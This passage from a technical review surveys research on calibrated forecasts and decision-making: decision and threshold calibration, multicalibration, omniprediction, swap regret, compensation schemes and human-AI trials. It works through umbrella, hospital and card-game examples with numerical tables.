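Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum later showed that checking decision calibration is as hard as a well-known learning problem that probably has no fast solution. The method therefore may need an impractical amount of computing, even though it needs few cases. Their alternative, *projected smooth calibration*, protects anyone who asks whether the outcome belongs to some set, such as "cat or dog" or "any cancer". It requires the combined probability of every such set to be close to a calibrated forecast. Checking this takes time that grows as a power of the number of outcomes,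 but halving the permitted error roughly doubles the exponent in their guarantee. *Sample-efficient Multiclass Calibration under ℓp Error* (2025) proposes a measure between two older ones, one needing exponentially many cases and the other only polynomially many.

Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut (2025), in *Scalable Utility-Aware Multiclass Calibration*, check one user's payoffs at a time. For every case, they calculate the payoff the user expects from acting on the forecast. They then find the range of expected payoffs in which actual payoffs differ most from expected ones. This extends cutoff calibration error, which does the same with ranges of probabilities. The calculation remains manageable with many outcomes because it reduces each forecast's list of probabilities to a single number. It would detect the program's error in the melanoma example, where the doctor expects to lose 0.45 but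 loses 2.7. However, it tests only whether users' expected payoffs are accurate, and a user who correctly expects a poor payoff may still have had a better action available.

### Forecasts of quantities

A hospital planning its beds needs to forecast how long each patient will stay. A forecast of a quantity like this covers infinitely many possible outcomes, and is usually a curve giving the probability that the stay will last at most one day, at most two days, and so on.

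Forecasters usually test such curves for *average calibration*, which means that the actual stay is shorter than the forecast's 50% point for half of all patients, shorter than its 90% point for 90% of them, and so on. Forecasts can pass this test and still mislead the hospital. Suppose a forecaster says that half the patients will stay between 0 and 4 days and the other half between 4 and 8, with every length in each range equally likely. In fact, the first half stay between 2 and 4 days and the second half between 4 and 6, again spread evenly. All the short-stay patients fall in the upper half of their forecast range and all the long-stay patients in the lower half of theirs, so the errors cancel and the forecasts are average calibrated. The hospital books a new patient into a bed if the forecast chance of its occupant leaving within three days is at least 70%. For the short-stay patients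 that chance is 75%, so the hospital expects a clash in a quarter of these bookings, but clashes occur in half of them.

Sahoo, Zhao and colleagues proposed a stronger test in *Reliable Decisions with Threshold Calibration* (2021). A cutoff, such as three days, and a probability, such as 70%, split the patients into those whose forecast chance of leaving within three days is at most 70% and those whose chance is higher. Forecasts are *threshold calibrated* if they are average calibrated within both groups for every choice of cutoff and probability. Sahoo and colleagues proved that users who choose between two actions, and whose losses depend on which side of a cutoff the outcome falls, can always predict their average loss correctly if and only if the forecasts are threshold calibrated.

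Their correction method resembles the one for decision calibration. It finds the cutoff and probability with the largest error, uses them to divide the cases into groups, corrects each group separately, and repeats.

Sahoo and colleagues tested threshold calibration on MIMIC-III, a hospital patient database, with a neural network that forecast length of stay from laboratory results at admission. The simulated hospital scheduled a new patient for an elective procedure if a current patient seemed likely to leave soon. They tried 50 cutoffs and 50 ways of dividing a total loss of 10 between the two possible mistakes, with each of the 2,500 combinations representing a different user. Threshold calibration narrowed the gap between predicted and actual loss more than the other methods did, and left the actual loss about the same. Average calibration was less reliable, and in a second test, on protein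 data, it widened the gap at some cutoffs.

When the network could choose from a more flexible set of curves, correcting its forecasts towards full calibration increased both the gap and the actual loss. Sahoo and colleagues suspect that too few patients had similar forecasts for the correction to work on new patients. A weaker condition that the data can support may therefore serve users better than full calibration.

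### Acting on partly calibrated forecasts

These methods all try to improve the forecasts, but a user may have to act on forecasts that come with only a limited guarantee. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the user consider every way the true frequencies could depend on the forecast without breaking the guarantee, and choose the decision rule with the highest worst-case average payoff across these possibilities.

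A user trusts fully calibrated forecasts because the frequencies must equal the forecasts. If the forecasts come with no guarantee, the user ignores them and picks the action whose worst outcome is least bad, which for the umbrella carrier means taking the umbrella every day.

The umbrella example also covers an intermediate case, in which the carrier knows only that Ana's forecasts have the right average, 30%. A carrier who trusts each forecast does worst if it rains on 60% of the days when Ana says 10% and never when she says 50%. The average is still 30%, but the carrier earns −140 over 100 days. Carrying the umbrella every day earns −70 whatever the pattern, and no rule has a better worst case. Kiyani and colleagues prove more generally that if forecasts are right on average within each of several bins, the cautious user should respond to the average forecast in the bin and ignore differences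 within it.

Suppose the carrier also knows that the forecasts are right on average over the days when following them means leaving the umbrella, and over the days when it means taking the umbrella. Trusting the forecasts is then the best cautious rule. With more actions and outcomes, the condition is that for each action, in the cases where following the forecast means choosing that action, the average forecast probability of every outcome matches its frequency. This is a version of decision calibration for a single user, and checking it takes only one test per action.

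Under this condition, the payoff from trusting the forecasts and choosing the best response to them depends only on the averages that the tests fix. It is therefore the same in every case that the guarantee allows, so the worst-case payoff equals the predicted payoff. The guarantee also allows the forecasts to be exactly right, so any other rule's worst-case payoff is at most that rule's predicted payoff. No rule has a higher predicted payoff than the best response, so none has a higher worst-case payoff.

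The conclusion still holds when the forecasts satisfy additional guarantees. A forecaster can also satisfy the tests for many users at once, so that all of them can follow the forecasts. If the tests hold only approximately, with errors of up to ε, a user who trusts the forecasts gets a worst-case payoff within m × L × ε of the best possible, where m is the number of actions and L measures how steeply payoffs change with the outcome.

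Kiyani and colleagues say that decision calibration recovers the trustworthiness of full calibration in this worst-case sense, but a user may still be able to do better than follow the forecasts' recommendations. Forecaster A, who says 40% when the frequency is 20% and 60% when it is 80%, passes the umbrella carrier's tests, because both forecasts recommend the umbrella and their average is right. Yet the carrier would earn 0.1 a day more by leaving the umbrella at home on the "40%" days. A carrier who knows only the guarantee can't know this, but one with a long record could find out.

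When forecasts fail these tests, the training method may still give users a guarantee. Many neural networks compute their forecast as a weighted sum in the last step and are trained to minimize squared error. After successful training, the average of p × (y − p) is zero, where p is the forecast and y is the outcome. Otherwise, scaling every forecast slightly up or down by the same factor would reduce the squared error, so training would not have finished. A cautious user can work out the worst outcome frequencies consistent with this condition and choose the best action for those frequencies.

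Kiyani and colleagues tested this rule on two datasets. In one, the user set daily staffing levels for a bicycle-rental scheme, using forecasts of the number of riders. In the other, the user chose how much to invest in California housing, using forecasts of house values. The table shows average payoffs on the ordinary test data and in two artificial worst cases in which the guarantee still holds.

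| | Ordinary data | Worst case for trusting | Worst case for the cautious rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycles: trust the forecasts | 0.474 | 0.393 | 0.402 |
| Bicycles: cautious rule | 0.463 | 0.412 | 0.410 |
| Housing: trust the forecasts | 0.216 | 0.155 | 0.160 |
| Housing: cautious rule | 0.207 | 0.166 | 0.164 |

The cautious rule gave slightly lower payoffs on ordinary data and slightly higher payoffs in the worst cases. For the bicycle scheme, it lost 0.011 on ordinary data and gained 0.019 in the case that hurts a trusting user most. If these were the only two possible situations, a manager who wanted the highest average payoff should be cautious only if the bad one had a probability above about 37%. For housing, the threshold is 45%. Those are high probabilities for a situation designed to be as harmful as possible, so the rule mainly suits users who need protection against a bad result.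 The housing test also effectively gives the user only two options, because the largest of the three investments is never the best choice at the costs chosen.

### Swap regret with more than two outcomes

The number of outcomes matters even more when a forecaster must make forecasts day by day against the worst possible weather. Foster and Vohra's limit on the total calibration error over T days rises from about T^(2/3) with two outcomes to about T^(10/11) with ten. Over a million days, ignoring constants, this limits the average daily error to 0.01 with two outcomes and 0.28 with ten.

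Swap regret is easier to control, because it depends only on the average errors in the regions where each action looks best. *Improved Multi-Dimensional Forecasting for Swap Regret* (Rivkin, Deo-Campo Vuong and colleagues, 2026) uses the shape of these regions. With three outcomes, the possible forecasts form a triangle, and a user with k actions divides it into k polygons. We can cut these polygons into smaller triangles, and the number of smaller triangles grows only in proportion to k. A forecaster who keeps the average error small on every possible triangle therefore protects every user, without knowing anyone's payoffs. The total swap regret of a user with k actions is then about √(kT), apart from a logarithmic factor. The best earlier guarantee was about k × T^(5/8), and its method took exponential time.

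For any larger number of outcomes, Rivkin and colleagues give a method whose swap regret is also near √(kT), times a factor that grows with the number of outcomes. The forecaster has to know the largest number of actions any user has. The method is also far too slow to use, because it lists every way a user could divide up the forecasts.

Both guarantees weaken as k grows. With two outcomes, Hu and Wu's method protects all users equally well, however many actions they have, and researchers had wondered whether the same was possible with more outcomes. Rivkin and colleagues give evidence that it probably isn't, at least without a breakthrough on calibration. They consider a version of the number-naming task in which the user names a list of probabilities. The user can name any list the forecaster has used, or its recalibrated version, so there are up to 2T actions. A user who trusts the forecasts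 names each list as stated, and the best swap replaces it with the recalibrated version. The swap regret is exactly half the total squared calibration error.

If a forecaster could keep every user's swap regret below, say, a multiple of T^0.9 regardless of the number of actions, that bound would apply to this user too, and the total calibration error would be at most a multiple of T^0.95, however many outcomes there were. This would be a major advance, because existing guarantees for calibration error approach T as the number of outcomes grows. The argument doesn't prove that such a forecaster is impossible, and it leaves open whether a smaller power of k could replace the factor of √k.

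## Users with extra information and groups hidden by the average

As stated, the theorem that users should act on calibrated forecasts leaves out users who have other information, such as a doctor who has examined the patient. Jessica Hullman (2024), writing on the blog *Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science*, objects that the theorem is close to a tautology. If users have only the forecast, and we judge them by their expected payoff, calibration is obviously enough for them to trust it. Hullman points out that if doctors should simply follow the forecast, we could automate the decision. Hospitals keep doctors in charge partly because they expect doctors to have information the model lacks, or to notice when its assumptions no longer hold.

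Experts don't always have useful extra information. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that statistical models usually match or beat experts in direct comparisons. But an expert who predicts less accurately than a model can still add useful information. The paper describes a test that checks whether the expert's judgments help predict outcomes among cases the model cannot distinguish.

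### When the sky and the forecast conflict

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, show that calibrated forecasts can keep a user with extra information from finding the best policy. The table adapts their construction to an umbrella carrier who looks at the sky before reading the forecast. Each filled cell covers 10 days.

| | Forecast 30% | Forecast 40% | Forecast 70% | Rain over the row |
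|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear sky | 1 wet | – | – | 10% |
| Cloudy sky | 1 wet | 7 wet | – | 40% |
| Dark sky | 7 wet | 1 wet | 7 wet | 50% |
| Rain over the column | 30% | 40% | 70% | |

The forecasts are calibrated, and it rains more often when the sky is darker. Yet under a dark sky, it rains less often after a 40% forecast than after a 30% one.

| Rule | Total payoff over 60 days |
|---|---|
| Follow the forecast alone (carry every day) | −36 |
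| Follow the sky alone (carry unless it is clear) | −30 |
| Leave the umbrella only when the forecast is 30% and the sky isn't dark | −24 |
| The same, but also leave it when the forecast is 40% and the sky is dark | −18 |

The last rule is the best, but it looks absurd. Under a dark sky, the carrier takes the umbrella when the forecast is 30% but leaves it at home when the forecast rises to 40%. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez assume that a rational user never becomes less willing to act when either signal rises. The best rule that meets this assumption earns −24. They prove that infinitely many cases like this exist, and that the problem can arise even if the forecast is the true probability given all the model's inputs.

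"Rational" is a strong word here, since anyone who had the table would use the last rule. In practice, the carrier would need a long record for every combination of sky and forecast to discover that rule. Despite the conflict, the forecast also helps, raising the carrier's payoff from −30 to −24.

Their remedy is to recalibrate the forecasts separately for each level of the user's own confidence. In the example, the forecast on cloudy days would change from 30% to 10% and from 40% to 70%. On dark days it would change from 30% to 70% and from 40% to 10%. A carrier who followed the recalibrated forecasts would earn −18. But the program needs the user's confidence level as an input before it gives its forecast, and it needs enough past cases at every level, including the rarest.

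Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez looked for such conflicts in 15,063 judgments that 471 people made with advice from a classifier. The advice improved people's judgments on all four tasks, but people with advice did better than the classifier alone on only one, recognizing cities. That task also had the least conflict between the two sources of confidence. This is weak evidence because the four tasks differ in many other ways, so the researchers also ran an experiment.

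In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025), 703 people played a card game. They saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed the colour of a card drawn from the whole pile. They then saw an AI's probability that the card was red and could change their guess. The researchers biased which cards people saw to control how much those cards conflicted with the AI's probability. When people's first guess was wrong, those in the groups with less conflict ended up with the better colour at least 15 percentage points more often. However, the groups also differed in what the players knew, because they saw different selections of cards.

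A fairer test of the remedy gave people the same cards but recalibrated the AI to their confidence. This reduced the worst conflict from 0.20 to 0.12 on the researchers' scale, but people chose the better colour only about 2 points more often. The evidence for this gain was weak among people whose first guess was wrong. The researchers expect more data and finer recalibration to help more.

Users may also not know how good the forecaster is. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) studies a user who combines an AI's estimate of some quantity with their own. If the user knows exactly how both estimates relate to the truth, any new information in the AI's estimate helps. If the user knows only that the AI's estimate has at least some minimum covariance with the truth, they can still be sure of gaining when the two estimates' errors are uncorrelated or negatively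 correlated. When the errors are positively correlated, a gain is guaranteed only if their covariance is small enough. For example, if half the variance in the user's own estimates is error, the covariance of the errors must be less than half that minimum.

Byun and Wilder found that the errors of people and language models were positively correlated on real forecasting and social science questions. Asking the models to consider what others might have missed reduced the correlation but didn't reliably remove it.

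### Multicalibration

A forecaster can also fail a group of people without anyone noticing, because the errors cancel in the average. Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk of a disease for each of 1,000 patients.

| | Patients | Who fall ill | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a certain medical history | 100 | 55 | 55% |
| Without it | 900 | 45 | 5% |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |

The forecast is calibrated. A doctor who loses 1 by treating a patient needlessly and 3 by missing a case has a treatment threshold of 25%. The forecast is below that threshold for every patient, so the doctor treats nobody and loses 300. Treating only the patients with the medical history would reduce the loss to 180, with 45 from needless treatments and 135 from missed cases.

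*Multicalibration*, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, requires forecasts to be calibrated within every group in a chosen collection. If the collection includes the patients with this history, the model can't give everyone 10%, but it could give those patients 55% and the others 5%. A doctor who knows whether a patient has the history can then act on the forecast as stated, because the theorem applies within each group. The groups can overlap, as patients with the history and patients over 65 might. But a doctor who uses both facts needs the forecasts to be calibrated for patients over 65 with the history, so that group must be in the collection too.

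The usual measure of multicalibration error multiplies each group's ECE by the group's share of the population and takes the largest product. Here the product for patients with the history is 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.045. If only 10 of 1,000 patients had the history, the same 45-point error would give 0.0045. Very small groups can therefore have large calibration errors even when the multicalibration error is low.

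### Omniprediction

The doctor with the 10% forecasts would have done better with a simple rule based on medical history. An *omnipredictor* is a single predictor that rules out this kind of regret for many users at once. For any loss function in a large family, a user who best-responds to its forecasts does about as well as they could have with the best model in a reference class. *Omnipredictors* (2021) introduced the idea and showed that multicalibrated predictors are omnipredictors for convex loss functions that don't change too steeply.

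The reason is easiest to see by comparing predicted losses with actual ones. Let ℓ(a, y) be the loss from action a when the outcome is y, and let f be a competing rule that chooses an action f(x) from the features x of the case. The rule's actual average loss minus the loss that the forecasts predict for it is

mean of [ℓ(f(x), 1) − ℓ(f(x), 0)] · (y − p).

Suppose this is zero for every competing rule, so the forecasts predict each rule's loss correctly. If the forecasts are also calibrated, they correctly predict the loss from best-responding. Then, as with decision calibration, no competing rule can have a lower actual loss than the best response.

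In the example, the 10% forecasts correctly predict a loss of 300 for treating nobody. They predict a loss of 360 for treating only the patients with the history, because they imply that 90 of those 100 patients are healthy. The actual loss of the second policy is 180, so the forecasts rank the two policies in the wrong order.

For a rule that chooses between two actions, the condition holds if the forecasts are right on average over the cases where the rule acts and over those where it doesn't. This condition, called *multiaccuracy*, is weaker than multicalibration, which checks every forecast value within each group. *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023) describes a later theorem that calibration and multiaccuracy together are enough for omniprediction, even when the loss functions aren't convex.

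An omnipredictor's guarantee covers only the rules in its reference class. If no rule in the class uses a patient's age, a doctor who uses it may do better than someone who best-responds to the predictions.

### What these guarantees cost

The table shows roughly how many cases a learner needs to keep the error below ε, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| | Cases needed | For ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
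| Calibration | 1/ε² | 10,000 |
| Multicalibration | 1/ε³ | 1,000,000 |
| Omniprediction | 1/ε² | 10,000 |

Calibration takes few cases because the learner can estimate the base rate and forecast it every time. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proved that the figure for multicalibration can't be improved if the number of groups may grow as ε shrinks. With a few fixed groups, 1/ε² cases are enough, because the learner can split the population by group membership and forecast the average in each part. The original 2018 method for multicalibration needed about 1/ε⁷ cases.

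A forecaster who only wants to serve many users shouldn't aim for multicalibration first. Gibbs and Tibshirani (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses*, proved that multicalibration is strictly harder to achieve than omniprediction. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (2025) also describes achieving omniprediction through multicalibration as resource-intensive.

Until recently, the multicalibration methods that needed the fewest cases chose their forecasts partly at random, so two identical patients could receive different risk forecasts. Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, removed the randomness while increasing the number of cases needed by at most logarithmic factors. The difficulty was with types of patient common enough for a single random draw to upset the calibration, but too rare for their risk to be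 estimated well. Noarov and Roth's method gives each type a range of plausible risks, which is narrower for common types, and keeps the forecast near that range.

Adding groups barely increases the data needed but can greatly increase the computation. With 20 yes/no facts about each patient, there are about 3.5 billion groups that fix some of the facts and leave the rest open. Noarov and Roth's bound for multicalibration grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. For an error of 0.01, it rises from about 1 million cases to 1.2 million, again ignoring constants. *Oracle Efficient Online Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (2023) explains that methods for a fixed dataset avoid checking every group by using a learning algorithm to search for those with large errors. Earlier methods for daily forecasting couldn't do this, so they were practical only for short lists of groups.

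### Calibrated forecasts can help one user and not another

Ana's and Ben's forecasts suited different users, but those users also faced different problems. In *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships*, Derr, Finocchiaro and Williamson (2025) construct a fairer comparison, in which two users would lose the same amount if they knew only the base rate.

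Suppose it rains on 50 of 100 days. Lou has a threshold of 20%, and loses 0.2 by acting needlessly and 0.8 by failing to act when it rains. Hal has a threshold of 80%, and loses 0.8 by acting needlessly and 0.2 by failing to act when it rains. If both know only the base rate, Lou acts every day and loses 0.2 on each of the 50 dry days. Hal never acts and loses 0.2 on each of the 50 wet days, so each of them loses 10 in total.

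Now a forecaster says 100% on 25 of the wet days and 33⅓% on the other 75 days, of which 25 are wet. These forecasts are calibrated. Hal acts on the 100% days and halves his loss. Lou still acts every day, because both forecasts are above 20%, and gains nothing. A second forecaster could say 0% on 25 of the dry days and 66⅔% on the rest, which would help Lou but not Hal.

| Loss over 100 days | Base rate only | First forecaster | Second forecaster |
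|---|---|---|---|
| Lou (threshold 20%) | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Hal (threshold 80%) | 10 | 5 | 10 |

Like Ana and Ben, the two forecasters are perfectly calibrated and have the same Brier score, here 0.167. In their example, Derr and colleagues use a forecaster who already knows the weather and hides some of that knowledge. They admit this is unrealistic, but real forecasters also choose which distinctions to work on. A hospital that improves its model mainly for high-risk patients makes a similar choice.

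Multicalibration doesn't solve this problem, because forecasts can be calibrated in every group and still be much more informative about some groups than others. Derr and colleagues cite a result that forecasts can be made equally trustworthy across groups without becoming less useful, but that making them equally useful may require making them less trustworthy.

### Compensation for a single decision

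Hullman also objects that users often have to answer for individual decisions. A doctor accused of negligence has to show that, given the information available, no better decision was possible for that patient. The doctor can't show this with a good calibration record, because two calibrated models can give the same patient different risk estimates.

In *Right Decisions from Wrong Predictions* (2021), Zhao and Ermon propose paying users compensation, so that what they receive matches what the forecast led them to expect. Their scheme uses fair bets. Suppose the forecast is p and the user takes action a. The forecaster pays the user

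[u(a, 1) − u(a, 0)] · (p − y),

where a negative amount means that the user pays the forecaster. Adding this to the user's own payoff gives p · u(a, 1) + (1 − p) · u(a, 0), the expected payoff according to the forecast, whatever happens.

| Forecast and action | Outcome | Own payoff | Compensation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, carry the umbrella | Rain | 0 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| 60%, carry the umbrella | Dry | −1 | +0.6 | −0.4 |
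| 10%, leave it | Rain | −3 | +2.7 | −0.3 |
| 10%, leave it | Dry | 0 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

A calibrated forecaster breaks even. On Ana's 50 days with a 10% forecast, she would pay out a total of 13.5 on the 5 wet days and collect a total of 13.5 on the 45 dry ones. Her colleague, who says 20% when it rains half the time, would lose 45 over 50 days. The scheme therefore moves the cost of miscalibration from the user to the forecaster.

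Users can exploit a simple version of such a scheme. For example, someone who has seen the rain radar could pretend to have a lot at stake and win the bet. Zhao and Ermon combine the bets with online learning, which adjusts the terms based on past results, and prove that users can't exploit their mechanism. They apply it to an airline that publishes the chance of a delay, so that passengers can confidently plan around it.

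The compensation guarantees the promised payoff but doesn't ensure that the user makes the best decision. If the forecast was 60% but there was no chance of rain, someone who carried an umbrella still receives −0.4, but would have had 0 by ignoring the forecast, leaving the umbrella behind and making no bet. The scheme also works only for losses that money can compensate for. An airline can pay a passenger who misses a meeting, but a payment doesn't restore a patient's health or show that the doctor chose well.

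### Forecasts that change what they predict

When acting on a forecast changes the outcome, each action has its own frequency, and the record shows only the frequency for the action people took. The theorem's proof therefore fails at the step that uses the same frequency p̂ to calculate the average payoff of every action.

Sometimes no calibrated forecast exists. Suppose 40% of certain patients get worse without treatment and 10% get worse with it, and doctors treat whenever the forecast risk of getting worse is above 25%. Then 10% get worse if the forecast is above 25%, and 40% get worse otherwise. Every forecast is therefore wrong, although a forecast of 40% leads to the right decision.

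A calibrated forecast can also do great harm. Suppose doctors stop intensive treatment when the forecast chance of death is above 80%. A model gives some patients a 90% chance of death, the doctors stop treating them intensively, and 90% die. The forecast matches the outcomes, but if only 50% would have died with treatment, 40 of every 100 patients died because the doctors acted on it. Calibration usually guarantees both "no surprises" and "no regrets", but only the first holds here, since the doctors got the results they expected but would have saved more patients by continuing treatment.

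Some forecasts are made so that people can change the outcome. Derr and colleagues discuss a Wisconsin system that predicts which pupils will graduate from high school on time and sorts them into three risk categories, so that the authorities can help those at risk. Its probabilities aren't calibrated, but pupils in the high-risk category graduate less often than the others. Derr and colleagues argue that this ranking is all the authorities need, because their policy depends only on the categories. But the pupils most likely to drop out aren't necessarily those who would benefit most from extra help. To find those pupils, the authorities would need to forecast each pupil's chance of graduating both with help and without it.

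### Randomised trials

A randomised trial can compare what happens with and without a forecast. A reader who commented on Hullman's post argues that only a trial, or something close to one, can show that a model improves decisions. A model that predicts very well may still be useless if its forecasts come when nobody needs them, if nobody can act on them, or if it doesn't fit the way people work.

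The reader's example of a success is a randomised trial by Tarabichi and colleagues (2021) of a system that warned emergency department doctors and pharmacists about patients who might have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Patients received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours with the warnings and 3 hours without them, and deaths fell very slightly. In the comment on Hullman's post, the reader calls this a small gain that was very hard to achieve, even with a reasonably well-calibrated model.

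No one could have predicted those 42 minutes from an offline score, because they depended on whether the staff already suspected sepsis, whether they noticed the warning, and how quickly they could respond. Saving time doesn't necessarily raise payoffs, since some patients may receive antibiotics they don't need. The trial tested the whole warning system, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from calibration.

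More recent experiments vary the forecast itself, though with lay people and low stakes. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, found that calibrating a model was not enough to make non-experts' decisions follow its predictions. Their decisions followed the predictions more closely when the researchers also adjusted the displayed numbers using prospect theory, which describes how people misjudge probabilities when they make choices. The adjustment did not change how much people said they trusted the model. Following a forecast more closely raises payoffs only if the forecast is good enough to rely on, so the closer match alone doesn't show that the decisions improved.

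In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged whether images of white blood cells showed signs of cancer. They practised with a model that was right 94% of the time and were then tested without it. One group saw the model's original probabilities, which were too cautious given its accuracy. Another saw recalibrated probabilities, and a third saw only yes/no answers.

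| Display during practice | Calibration error before | Change after practice | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, too cautious | 0.063 | −0.020 | +3.8 points |
| Recalibrated | 0.062 | almost none | +3.0 points |
| Yes/no only | 0.067 | almost none | +2.6 points |

Only the group that saw the miscalibrated forecasts became better calibrated, as measured by the part of the Brier score lost to miscalibration. A calibrated model that is nearly always right has to give probabilities close to 0% or 100%, and novices already used such numbers too often. The miscalibrated forecasts were more cautious, and the group that saw them learned to give less extreme answers, but it didn't become clearly better than the other groups at telling the cells apart. A hospital choosing what to display may therefore have to decide whether to help doctors with the current case or train them for cases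 they will judge alone.
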